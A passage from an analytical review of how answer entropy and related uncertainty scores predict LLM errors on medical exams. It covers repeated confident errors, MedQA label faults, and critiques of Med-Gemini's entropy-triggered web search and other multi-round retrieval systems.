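$$A = s\,A_{\text{repeat}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{vary}}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC of entropy was 0.46 for repeated errors and 0.88 for other errors. With those values, raising the share of repeated errors from 30% to 60% lowers the overall AUROC from 0.75 to 0.63. Entropy can therefore become a worse predictor of error as models improve, if repeated errors make up more of the errors that remain. This is consistent with the tiny Llama's strong result in Testoni and Calixto's tests.

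A second model can catch some of these mistakes. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The overlap would probably be larger on a four-option exam, which has three wrong answers per question. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, adding a probe of the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.83 to 0.88. The larger model's probe alone reached 0.87, so most of the improvement may come from consulting a better model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama still raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.85.

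### Clinical questions that punish habit

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, published in November 2025, introduced 100 deliberately unfair multiple-choice questions to test for repeated mistakes in medicine. The questions are built around the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a familiar solution where it doesn't fit. One mentions an anticoagulant, which usually points to a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Another concerns blood pressure in an amputated limb, and OpenAI's o1 got it wrong by inventing a cuff for the forehead. Fifty-three of the questions include an option to seek more information.

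Five physicians averaged 66%. The four best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. The team ran each question 15 times and computed confidence in two ways, from the entropy of the answers and from their agreement. All four models were overconfident by both measures, and smaller models were even more so. The team tested versions available in December 2024, so newer models may do better.

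The sampling method probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence. The team set the temperature to zero where it could and varied the prompt between runs by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. At that setting, a model that gives one option a 55% probability and another 45% will pick the first every time unless the change in age reverses their order, whereas ordinary sampling would produce both answers. The experiment is convincing evidence that models repeatedly give the same wrong answer, but weaker evidence that their answer entropy would be low at the temperatures used in most other studies.

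The paper's plots of confidence against accuracy are better evidence of overconfidence than its summary measure, the Brier score, which gets worse on hard questions even for a perfectly calibrated model. Such a model scores 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.25 if it is right half the time.

On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians were wrong. The paper calls DeepSeek-R1 "confidently incorrect" on eight of these, meaning that it was right in at most 4 of 15 runs. A model can meet this definition without being confident, because its wrong answers could be spread over several options and have high entropy.

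The team also takes the model's decisiveness as a sign that the questions are sound, reasoning that ambiguous or mislabelled questions would produce unsteady answers. This holds for ambiguous questions but not for mislabelled ones, because a model that reliably finds the correct answer would contradict a wrong answer key in every run, as would a good doctor. The team inspected the questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and the physicians had decisively missed and found no systematic flaws, which is better evidence than the model's decisiveness.

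### False claims that follow other false claims

In long answers, a model also tends to follow a false statement with text consistent with it. An answer that wrongly diagnoses bacterial pneumonia may then recommend an antibiotic without any sign of doubt, because the antibiotic follows from the diagnosis.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested whether semantic entropy still flags these later claims. Four Qwen3 models wrote long answers on general topics, and a Claude model with web search checked each factual claim. The table compares the first false claim in an answer with false claims that directly follow another false claim.

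| Model | Entropy, first false claim | Entropy, following false claims | Number of first claims | Number of following claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Entropy is 28% to 34% lower for the following claims, which are also almost four times as common. The paper's explanation compares the model's probability for the next token, $p_M$, with that of a stronger model, $p_O$. Let $\delta = \log p_M - \log p_O$. Averaged over the tokens the model might write,

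$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The first term is the square of the average gap between the two models, and the second is the spread of that gap from token to token. Entropy depends only on $p_M$, so it can't determine the second term. At the first false claim, entropy and the spread rise together. Entropy then falls halfway back in less than one token, while the spread takes three to five tokens to do the same.

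Chakrabarti's claim that entropy-based detectors are blind to this kind of error is stronger than the experiment supports. Two quantities can be correlated even if one doesn't determine the other. More importantly, the table compares false claims only with other false claims. A detector has to separate false claims from true ones, and it might do so as well as before if true claims late in an answer also have lower entropy. The result shows a weaker signal, but we don't know how much that hurts detection.

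Each new sample on an exam question starts its reasoning from the beginning and may avoid a mistake made in another sample, so the entropy of the final answers can still reveal the model's uncertainty. Entropy can't reveal it if every sample starts with the same wrong diagnosis. The experiment differs from that case, and because it leaves out reasoning chains and medical questions, it doesn't show how often the case occurs.

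### Semantic energy

One proposed remedy uses the model's raw token scores (logits), which contain information that is lost when they are converted to probabilities. Two candidates with raw scores of 22 and 20 get probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do two with scores of 4 and 2. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that the higher scores indicate a topic the model met more often in training, so raw scores should help to distinguish between two questions that each get unanimous answers.

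Their method samples several answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. For a group $C$ among $n$ samples, where answer $x$ has $L_x$ tokens with raw scores $z_t$, the energy is

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in C}\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t=1}^{L_x} z_t$$

Lower energy means more confidence. Because the sum is divided by all $n$ samples, energy also depends on how many samples agree. If the matching answers have an average raw score of 20, the energy is −20 when all five samples match and −12 when only three do.

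The tests used two models on general-knowledge questions in Chinese and English. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions where all the samples had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero on all of these questions, so its AUROC in those columns is 0.50.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic energy, all questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Semantic energy, unanimous answers |
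|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.72 | 0.76 | 44% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 0.70 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.62 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese | 0.77 | 0.80 | 23% | 0.59 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, English | 0.75 | 0.81 | 14% | 0.66 |

The average gain of 0.13 on unanimous answers is measured against a score that is the same for every question. Token probabilities would be a fairer baseline. Using other models and questions, Tan and colleagues found that token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.63 on repeated errors, so semantic energy's advantage over them could be small. Even an AUROC of 0.67 is a weak signal for guiding a search.

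The method is also open to a theoretical objection, because adding 10 to every raw score changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. Training therefore doesn't directly push the scores toward any particular level. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem and attribute the useful behaviour of raw scores to side effects of how models are initialized and regularized, which could vary from one model to the next. The method requires raw scores, so it can't be used with commercial services that return only probabilities. It hasn't been tested on medical exams and may not work there.

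### The physicians who re-marked MedQA

A model's confident answer may be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. To check for this, Saab and colleagues recruited 18 primary care physicians in the United States to review all 1,273 MedQA test questions. At least three physicians rated each question, and each rating took 255 seconds on average, for a total of at least 270 hours.

The physicians first saw the question and its four options without the official answer. They selected every option they thought appropriate, reported whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or a lab result, and judged whether having it would change their answer. They then saw the official answer and could revise their own. This order kept the official answer from influencing their views on missing information.

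| Fault | How the study identified it | Share of questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Physicians reported that the question refers to something absent | 3.8% | 48 |
| Label error | Physicians rejected the official answer even after seeing it | 2.9% | 37 |
| Ambiguity | Physicians still chose more than one option after seeing the official answer | 0.7% | 9 |

These shares are averages over simulated committees. For each question, a program drew three of the available ratings at random, with replacement, and counted a fault only if it appeared in all three. It repeated this 1,000 times. If two of a question's three physicians reject the key, all three drawn ratings are rejections with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, so the question adds 0.3 of a label error to the total. If only one physician rejects it, the question adds 0.04. The 2.9% is therefore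 an expected share and doesn't correspond to a fixed list of 37 bad questions.

To support these exclusions, Saab and colleagues report that individual ratings agreed with the committees' verdicts 94.0% of the time for missing information, 87.6% for label errors and 94.6% for ambiguity. But agreement can be high simply because faults are rare. A physician who never reported a label error would have agreed with the committees on 97.1% of the questions.

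The physicians' answers give a better idea of how hard the task was. On average, two physicians' selections overlapped by about 50% before they saw the answer key and about 75% afterwards. Some of that rise may come from physicians recognizing a better answer, and some may come from deferring to the key, which would hide label errors. But the physicians were generalists answering specialist questions and were not told to look anything up, so some of the label errors they reported may be their own mistakes.

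### How many of Med-Gemini's errors were the exam's fault

Removing the questions with missing information or label errors raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% (±0.2 points between committees). Saab and colleagues conclude that the model's mistakes fall disproportionately on faulty questions. They do, but most of the mistakes are on other questions. An accuracy of 91.1% means about 113 errors. Removing 6.7% of the questions leaves about 1,188, and 91.8% accuracy on those means about 97 errors. The model therefore got about 16 of the 85 or so removed questions wrong. That error rate, 19%, is twice the overall rate, but those 16 errors are only about one in seven of the model's mistakes.

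A looser rule, which removed a question on at least two votes out of three, raised accuracy to 92.9% while discarding up to 20.9% of the test. By the same arithmetic, about 70 errors remain. Most of Med-Gemini's mistakes were on questions the physicians considered sound.

If Med-Gemini made only about 16 mistakes on the removed questions, it must have chosen the official answer on at least 21 of the roughly 37 questions where the physicians rejected that answer. The physicians may have been wrong, or the model, whose training included more than 10,000 other MedQA questions, may have learned which answers this exam tends to mark correct. Darwin, the model with a perfect score on MedQA, must have given the official answer to every disputed question.

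Faulty keys limit how well any uncertainty score can appear to work. Imagine a score that is zero for every correct answer and positive for every real mistake, and suppose that 16 of Med-Gemini's 113 errors were really correct answers marked against a bad key. Those 16 tie with the right answers, so the measured AUROC is

$$\frac{97 + 16 \times 0.5}{113} = 0.93$$

A newer model with 45 errors, including the same 16, would have a ceiling of 0.82. As models improve, faulty questions account for a larger share of the remaining errors, so MedQA becomes a worse test of how well entropy predicts error.

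### Entropy on the faulty questions

In the Med-Gemini paper, Saab and colleagues report that their entropy score tends to be higher on the faulty questions than on sound ones, with a p-value of 0.033 in a t-test. The test doesn't compare wrong answers with right ones. Neither the paper's results for the text benchmarks nor the appendix on them gives an AUROC, a selective prediction result or any other measure of how well entropy predicts Med-Gemini's errors.

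The p-value and the number of questions together allow a rough estimate of how large the difference is. If the test was an ordinary two-sided t-test comparing about 94 faulty questions with the other 1,179, a p-value of 0.033 corresponds to a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, that would give an AUROC of about 0.56 for telling faulty questions from sound ones. Many entropy scores are exactly zero, so they aren't normally distributed and this figure is only a guide. It suggests that entropy differs slightly between faulty and sound questions, but too little to identify individual faulty ones.

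Even a slight tendency for faulty questions to raise entropy complicates its use in Med-Gemini, whose search procedure treats high entropy as a sign of missing knowledge. Some of the disagreement among sampled answers that triggers a search comes from flaws in the exam questions.

### Vague questions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, directly measured the connection between entropy and defective questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite questions from MedQA and two other medical exams by leaving out context, replacing specific terms with vague ones or adding a mild contradiction. One original question describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, who has had burning on urination for a day, and includes her temperature, blood pressure and examination findings. In the rewritten version, a pregnant woman has pain while urinating, home remedies haven't helped, and the question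 is how best to help her. Two people checked 200 rewrites and judged 96% of them ambiguous.

Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then answered both versions. Here an AUROC of 1 would mean that every vague question scores higher than every clear one.

| Model | Semantic entropy, MedQA | Semantic entropy, all three exams | Probe of hidden states, all three exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 | 1.00 |
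| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.53–0.61 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.45 | 0.45–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |

Semantic entropy barely distinguishes a vague question from a clear one, which fits the rough estimate of 0.56 for Med-Gemini. When the researchers replaced the vague questions that the probe flagged with the originals, to imitate a user who clarifies, accuracy on MedQA rose by 5 to 16 percentage points. Vague wording thus made the models less accurate without making their answers much more scattered. Similarly, when Machcha and colleagues removed key clues, uncertainty hardly rose. A faulty question can therefore produce a confident error, so the two failures of entropy overlap.

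The probe's near-perfect results seem to overstate how well it detects ambiguity. Liu and colleagues describe each pair of questions as differing only in ambiguity, but the rewrite in their example is also much shorter, drops every number and replaces clinical language with everyday speech. A probe trained on a few hundred such pairs could learn to recognize the length or style of a GPT-4o rewrite. A better test would use complete questions that are short and plain, and long, technical questions that lack a crucial fact.

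Asking the model to rate the question's clarity did better than semantic entropy in eight of the twelve comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen on MedQA. It took about a second per question, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for semantic entropy. For some models, this quick check for vagueness could therefore run before the slower check for disagreement. But the clarity rating was no better than chance for BioMistral on one of the exams, so it would need testing on each model.

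### Rephrased questions

Repeated sampling keeps the wording of a question fixed, but a model can give the same answer ten times and then change it when the question is rephrased. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured this in models that answer questions about medical images. Google's MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 18.2% of rephrasings, and the larger MedGemma-27B on 9.4%. On the 500 hardest questions, GPT-5-mini changed its answer on 19.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.8%. The selection favoured questions on which many models had changed their answers, so the rates for ordinary questions should be lower.

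For yes-or-no questions, there is a reason to expect entropy to predict some of these switches. Suppose a rephrasing lowers the model's margin, its raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no", by 0.5.

| Margin before | Probability of "yes" before | Answer-token entropy before (bits) | Probability of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.99 | 43% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.28 | 92% |

Only the first answer switches to "no." A single pass through the model can distinguish the two answers if rephrasing changes the margin by similar amounts across questions. Some wordings may change it much more, in which case a low-entropy answer can also switch.

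Stable answers are not necessarily accurate either. A model that ignores the image and always answers "no" will give the same answer to any rephrasing that keeps the question's meaning.

Rephrasing the question before each sample could expose some errors that repeating the same prompt would miss, much as shuffling the options can expose a preference for the first letter. This requires more wordings but no additional answers. The wordings have to be equivalent, though, and in medicine a small change can matter. For example, an unclear scan may justify answering "no" to both "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" and "Can pneumonia be ruled out?", even though they sound like the same question.

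## The Med-Gemini experiment with uncertainty-guided search

An entropy score that misses some errors can still be useful if acting on it corrects more answers than it spoils. Saab and colleagues tried this in April 2024 with Med-Gemini, which searched the web when its sampled answers disagreed and scored 91.1% on MedQA. That is no longer a record, since newer models score higher after answering each question only once. The experiment still matters because it used answer entropy to decide when to search on a medical exam. Accuracy clearly rose, though it is harder to establish how much of the rise came from entropy.

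### Training the model to use search results

The version for difficult text questions, Med-Gemini-L 1.0, began as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model in Google's first Gemini family. MedQA supplies correct answers to its training questions but no reasoning, and expert explanations for thousands of questions would have taken a long time to write. Saab and colleagues therefore used self-training, in which a model learns from its own selected output:

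1. The model writes search queries for a training question, and a web search returns results.
2. It writes two chains of thought, one without the results and one with them. Five expert examples of each kind show it what to do, and the examples with search quote the helpful passages.
3. The team discards every chain of thought that leads to a wrong answer.
4. The team trains the model on the rest and has the improved model write new chains of thought. This cycle continues until performance stops improving.

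The training data included 10,177 plain MedQA questions, 20,354 examples with reasoning, 260 long answers to health questions, and 65 summaries of medical notes. The examples with reasoning amount to exactly two chains of thought per question, so either the model eventually answered every training question correctly in both ways, or the count was made before the filter was applied.

The filter checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning can pass. In the published example of the woman with heavy periods, the chain of thought describes her clotting time as prolonged. It leaves out the second normal range in the retrieved passage, and by that range her clotting time isn't prolonged. It also presents a reworded sentence as a quotation. The answer is correct, so the example stayed in the training data. Examples like this could teach a model to pick the sentence that suits its answer and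 skip the rest of the passage.

### The search loop

To answer a test question, the model first generates several chains of thought. A program computes the entropy of their final answers. If the entropy is at or below a threshold, the model's answer is chosen by majority vote. Otherwise, the model uses the conflicting responses to write three search queries intended to resolve the conflict. The search results are added to the prompt, and the model answers the question again.

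```
results = empty
repeat up to 4 times:
    sample n chains of thought, given the question and results
    p = share of samples for each answer option
    H = -sum of p * log2(p)
    if H <= threshold:
        return the most common answer
    queries = 3 queries written from the conflicting samples
    results = results + web search results for the queries
sample n chains of thought, given the question and results
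return the most common answer
```

Two details here are guesses. Saab and colleagues describe four rounds that each end with a search, but the last search can only help if the model answers again, so this version adds a final vote. They also don't specify whether new search results are added to the old ones or replace them. With ten samples per vote, this version would generate 50 chains of thought and 12 queries for a question on which the model's answers remain too uncertain to stop searching.

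Med-Gemini uses the entropy score to determine whether to search, and bases its queries on the competing answers. Saab and colleagues cite a 1984 paper on Pathfinder, an early diagnostic program, for the score.

Here is an invented example with ten samples and a threshold of 0.5 bits. An eight-year-old boy has brief staring spells, which an EEG confirms as absence seizures, and he has also had two convulsive seizures. The question is which drug to try first. The correct answer is valproate, because it treats both kinds of seizure, while ethosuximide treats only the staring spells.

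| Vote | Ethosuximide | Valproate | Carbamazepine | Phenytoin | Entropy (bits) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.36 | Search |
| Second | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | Search |
| Third | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | Return valproate |

In the first vote, half the samples give ethosuximide as the answer, based only on the staring spells. One of the model's three queries is about whether ethosuximide prevents convulsive seizures, and a search result shows that it doesn't. Three samples still give ethosuximide in the second vote, so the next queries are about which drug doctors recommend for a child with both kinds of seizure. After the third vote, the entropy is below the threshold and the loop stops.

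The loop could also have stopped at the wrong answer. If the first search had returned general pages on absence seizures, which usually recommend ethosuximide, the votes might have moved to 9-1 for that drug. The entropy would again be 0.47 bits.

*ThinkRetrieve* (2026) offers some evidence on this from mathematics, using a method that retrieves similar problems while a model reasons. On hard competition problems, retrieval lowered the average entropy of the final answers from 1.51 to 0.96 nats (2.18 to 1.38 bits) and raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. When the search found a problem with a similar structure, the model's answers often converged on the correct one. The entropy and accuracy figures are averages, so a drop in entropy doesn't prove that a particular answer is right.

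### From 87.2% to 91.1%

An ablation measures the contribution of a system's parts by removing them. On MedQA, Saab and colleagues found that self-training added 3.2 percentage points and that search raised accuracy from 87.2% to 91.1%. They plot the accuracy after each round in a chart and report in the text that every round brought an improvement, but there they give only the first and last figures. The wording suggests that 87.2% is the score of the self-trained model before any search. If they measured the effect of self-training at the same point, the results were:

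| Version | Accuracy | Right answers out of 1,273 |
|---|---|---|
| No self-training, no search | About 84.0% | 1,069 |
| Self-training, no search | 87.2% | 1,110 |
| Self-training and four rounds of search | 91.1% | 1,160 |

Search therefore cut the number of errors by about 50, from 163 to 113. The standard error of the final score, which measures how much it would vary between exams of this size, is about 0.8 points. Even if the two scores came from different sets of questions, a gap of 3.9 points would be about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

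The improvement from each individual round is less certain. Saab and colleagues describe each one as significant, but the average gain per round was only 12 or 13 questions. A round that corrected 13 answers and spoiled none would be a clear improvement. A round that corrected 40 and spoiled 27 would have the same net gain, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. The published results include only accuracy, not the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers needed to distinguish these cases.

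Without search, Med-Gemini's lead over Med-PaLM 2, Google's previous medical model, shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.7. Med-Gemini with search beat GPT-4 with Medprompt, which scored 90.2%, by 0.9 points, or about 11 questions. That is roughly one standard error, so the two systems were practically tied. Medprompt, a prompting method from Microsoft, adds similar solved questions to the prompt and takes a vote over answers generated with the options in different orders, but it doesn't search the web. So a different model got almost the same score without search, though this doesn't show that Med-Gemini could have.

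The 3.2-point gain from self-training can't be attributed to better use of search results, because the same training also included reasoning without search. A fuller ablation would run the search loop on a model trained only on the examples without search results. If that model gained just as much from the loop, training on examples with search results would be unnecessary.

### One round on difficult diagnoses

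The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes case conferences in which an expert discusses a difficult case and the journal then reveals the diagnosis. Med-Gemini listed ten possible diagnoses for each of 303 such cases. With one round of search, its top-10 accuracy, the share of cases with the correct diagnosis on the list, was 72.3%. This was 4.0 points, or 12 cases, higher than without search. The standard error of the 72.3% figure is about 2.6 points.

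Med-Gemini also scored 13.2 points higher than AMIE, an earlier Google system for diagnosis, but 9.2 of those points remain when search is off. Med-Gemini listed the correct diagnosis first in 30.7% of cases, compared with 29.2% for AMIE.

Saab and colleagues also give results for the four specialties with at least ten cases. The last column gives the change in top-10 accuracy as a number of cases.

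| Specialty | Cases | Top-1, without and with search | Top-10, without and with search | Change in top-10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 159 | 24.5% → 31.4% | 64.8% → 74.8% | +16 |
| Neurology | 42 | 31.0% → 26.2% | 66.7% → 61.9% | −2 |
| Pediatrics | 33 | 21.2% → 12.1% | 45.5% → 48.5% | +1 |
| Psychiatry | 10 | 50.0% → 60.0% | 100.0% → 90.0% | −1 |

With search, the model got 16 more internal medicine cases right. This was more than its gain on the whole test, so it must have got about four fewer right among the other 144 cases, which include 59 from smaller specialties. These numbers are too small to show that search harms neurological diagnosis, but there is no sign of a benefit outside internal medicine. Clinicians working on the cases did better with search in all four specialties. In internal medicine, their top-10 accuracy rose from 34.6% to 47.8%.

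Some of the improvement could come from finding the published answer through search. The journal prints the diagnosis for every case, and other websites may discuss it. Questions in the style of the licensing exam also circulate online. The description of Med-Gemini's search step mentions no filter for pages that contain the test case or question. The model may not have found such pages, but a careful test would block them and check the results.

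The case study is also unclear about what triggers a search. The paper's entropy formula uses the share of samples for each answer choice, but a list of ten diagnoses is not a choice from a fixed set. If a program treated each complete list as an answer, ten samples would almost certainly produce ten different lists and an entropy of 3.32 bits, and any sensible threshold would lead to a search on every case. Using only the first diagnosis on each list would give a more useful score, provided the program recognized that "TB" and "tuberculosis" are the same disease. Semantic entropy could handle this, but Saab and colleagues don't mention using it. They also don't explain how the system combines several lists into a final one when it doesn't search.

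The result is therefore evidence about adding search to diagnosis, but not much evidence about entropy as a trigger. GeneTuring, a set of 600 genomics questions in 12 groups, is even less informative. After one round of search, Med-Gemini beat the best earlier scores in seven groups, tied in one and did worse in four. It got 83.0% of gene locations right, against 61.0% for GPT-4, but scored 0% in three groups. One of these involved matching DNA sequences to the human genome, a task for which ordinary web pages are little help. GeneGPT did better, but Saab and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because it queries specialist databases. The accuracies exclude questions that the model declined to answer, and there is no comparison with the same model without search.

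### Controls that the ablation lacks

When the MedQA experiment adds search, it changes several things at once. The model gets more attempts and new text, only on questions with high entropy, and the text comes from queries about the conflict. Separating these influences requires at least four further comparisons:

| Comparison with the full loop | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| As many samples and rounds, but no search | The effect of extra votes |
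| Search on every question | What the system loses or saves by skipping questions with low entropy |
| Search on as many questions, chosen at random | The value of entropy in choosing questions |
| Queries written from the question alone | The value of aiming at the conflict |

Repeated voting can make uncertainty appear to go away even if the search results are useless. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the search results don't change these odds. With ten samples and a threshold of 0.5 bits, the loop stops only if at least nine samples agree. The chance of this is 38% at each vote, but about 90% that it happens at least once in five votes.

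Answers can also change by chance. If the model's true shares on the seizure question were 50%, 40% and 10%, ten new samples would put valproate alone in first place about 30% of the time. Such changes also turn right answers into wrong ones on other questions, so they are unlikely to explain a net gain of 50. They could contribute to it, though, because stopping at a strong majority favours the model's most probable answer.

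The way a system combines its samples can matter even more. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the base model, gives three scores for Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. None involved search:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 84.0% |
| Majority vote over 32 chains of thought | 85.0% |
| Majority vote if agreement passes a threshold, otherwise the greedy answer | 90.0% |

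The last method gained six points over greedy decoding, more than Med-Gemini gained from search on MedQA. The figures imply that replacing the vote with the greedy answer on low-agreement questions added five points to the total score, so for this model a split vote was often less reliable than a single answer. For GPT-4, by contrast, a vote over 32 samples raised the score from 84.2% to 87.3%, and the threshold added nothing.

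Medical training may have removed this weakness in Ultra, and the exams differ. Still, the greedy answer would be an obvious alternative to search when Med-Gemini's votes split, because Google had already used it on the same base model. The ablation text also doesn't specify whether 87.2% is the score for a single answer or a vote. If it is for a single answer, some of the gain attributed to search may come from voting.

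Another option is to ask the model again without giving it new information. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by prompting models to reconsider their answers to puzzles and mathematics problems. The study compared the 20% of problems with the highest entropy on the first attempt with the rest, and checked whether entropy predicted success on the second attempt after controlling for the result of the first. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, the association was small and not statistically significant. This gives little reason to think that a second attempt alone helps most when entropy is high. But the study measured entropy over the text of the reasoning, not over final answers, and none of the problems were medical.

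The case for searching on every question depends on how many low-entropy answers are wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, examined this with Qwen3-8B, an open model, in an existing system that resembles Med-Gemini's. The system samples eight answers and, if they disagree, writes search queries based on the disagreement. It repeats this until all eight agree or it has completed eight rounds. On MedQA, the first eight answers agreed on 746 questions, or 59% of the test, so the system didn't search on those questions. It got 100 of them wrong.

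To test unanimous answers, Wang and colleagues searched for evidence against them and told the model to play devil's advocate. Across their tests, the model abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. At those rates, it would abandon 14 to 27 wrong answers and 21 to 36 right ones among the 746 MedQA answers. The search would do more harm than good, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than six to one and not every abandoned wrong answer would be replaced with a right one.

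Queries without the devil's-advocate instruction might turn fewer right answers into wrong ones, so this is only a rough guide to the effect of searching on every question. But it suggests that skipping unanimous questions can protect accuracy as well as save searches. The balance would be different on a harder exam such as MedXpertQA, where 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong and searching could therefore ruin few right ones.

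Choosing questions for search at random would probably work less well than choosing them by entropy. Med-Gemini made about 163 errors before search, and the loop's net gain was 50 right answers. Even if search corrected every error it was used on, a random selection would have to include at least 31% of the questions, on average, to match that gain. Saab and colleagues don't report the share of questions on which Med-Gemini searched, so we can't tell how demanding this comparison is. Comparing entropy with searching on every question, or with a score that takes less computation, would be a harder test.

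The team could easily have tested ordinary queries, because the model had already written queries from the question alone during self-training. Queries about the conflict between answers have a clear advantage when the right answer is among the leading candidates, but they can lead the search away from it when it is not. If the seizure votes had split between ethosuximide and carbamazepine, the queries might have compared those two drugs without mentioning valproate, the right answer. The search results could then have produced agreement on a wrong answer.

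### Unpublished settings and replication

The description of the method gives neither the number of samples nor the entropy threshold, and both affect which questions trigger a search. With ten samples and a threshold of 0.5 bits, an 8-2 split triggers a search, but with a threshold of 1 bit, even a 5-5 tie doesn't. The temperature, the search engine and the amount of text taken from each result would also affect the outcome.

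It is also unclear how Saab and colleagues chose the threshold and the limit of four rounds. For the voting rule on MMLU, Google tuned the threshold on separate validation questions. If Saab's team instead chose the settings that scored best on the MedQA test itself, the 91.1% would be somewhat too high.

Other researchers couldn't simply run Med-Gemini and vary these settings. Corrado and Barral wrote in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (May 2024) that the model was not commercially available and invited interested organizations to apply for research partnerships. No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the MedQA ablation.

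Wang and colleagues studied a similar system, but their experiment doesn't replicate Med-Gemini's. Their system uses a much smaller model without Med-Gemini's training, searches a fixed collection of medical texts instead of the web, and starts a search whenever its sampled answers disagree at all. They also wanted to predict which answers are wrong rather than measure how much search improves them. Answers were wrong more often when the system took more rounds to finish. Hard questions take more rounds, so this doesn't mean that additional searches cause errors. But agreement in a late round deserves less trust than agreement in the first, even though the final entropy is zero in both cases.

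## Other systems that retrieve in several rounds

Med-Gemini's search loop raised its MedQA accuracy by 3.9 points, but any system that searches several times might have gained as much. Several medical systems search in rounds without an entropy threshold, either running a fixed number of rounds or letting the model decide when it has enough evidence. In their own tests, these systems scored about 3 to 7 points higher on MedQA with several rounds than with one. Some of that gain has other causes, and one attempt to reproduce it mostly failed.

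### i-MedRAG and its follow-up questions

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* that a single search usually uses the exam question itself as the query, which works badly when the question doesn't name what to look up. In one MedQA question, a man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears a week after chemotherapy, and the task is to say how the unnamed drug acts on the cancer. A system that searched once found nothing useful and gave no answer.

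i-MedRAG reached the answer in four rounds. Its first two queries, about how the chemotherapy drug for this cancer works and about side effects, didn't help. The third, about which of these drugs causes hearing loss, led to cisplatin. The fourth was about how cisplatin works. Cisplatin cross-links DNA, which was the correct option.

In each round, the model reads its earlier queries and their answers, then writes a set number of new queries. For each query, a search program fetches passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work, and the model writes a short answer from them. The next prompt includes only the queries and short answers, which saves space but leaves out passages that could correct a wrong answer. The system never stops early. Xiong and colleagues chose the number of rounds and queries for each model using 100 validation questions.

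| Model | No retrieval | One search (MedRAG) | i-MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.0% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 66.5% | 73.6% |

The paper's text gives 75.0% for Llama, but the averages in its results table fit 73.6%. On these figures, i-MedRAG scores 3.1 and 7.1 points higher than a single search, which adds less than 2 points. The multiple rounds may not explain all of this gain, because i-MedRAG writes its own queries even in the first round, while MedRAG searches with the exam question.

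Accuracy on MedQA tended to rise with the number of rounds for both models, so the extra rounds probably help. With more queries per round, it rose faster and levelled off sooner. On MMLU-Med, a set of mostly shorter and simpler medical questions, accuracy levelled off or began to fall after one or two rounds, and i-MedRAG beat a single search by only 0.4 points. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of queries.

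Later attempts to repeat the MedQA result have produced conflicting results. Huang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *SEMA-RAG*, ran i-MedRAG on five newer models. It scored lower than MedRAG on four of them, and 3.8 points lower on average across all five. They used three rounds for every model, whereas Xiong and colleagues had tuned the settings for each model. Some of the scores also look odd. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 65.1% without retrieval, no better than the much older GPT-3.5, and 83.2% with one search. The marking program may have been unable to read some of the answers Gemini gave without retrieval.

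### Hybrid-IR and its sub-questions

*Hybrid-IR* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) also runs a fixed number of rounds. The model splits the exam question into three sub-questions, searches 18 medical textbooks for each and writes three short answers. It then looks for gaps in what it has learned and writes three more sub-questions. After three rounds it answers the exam question.

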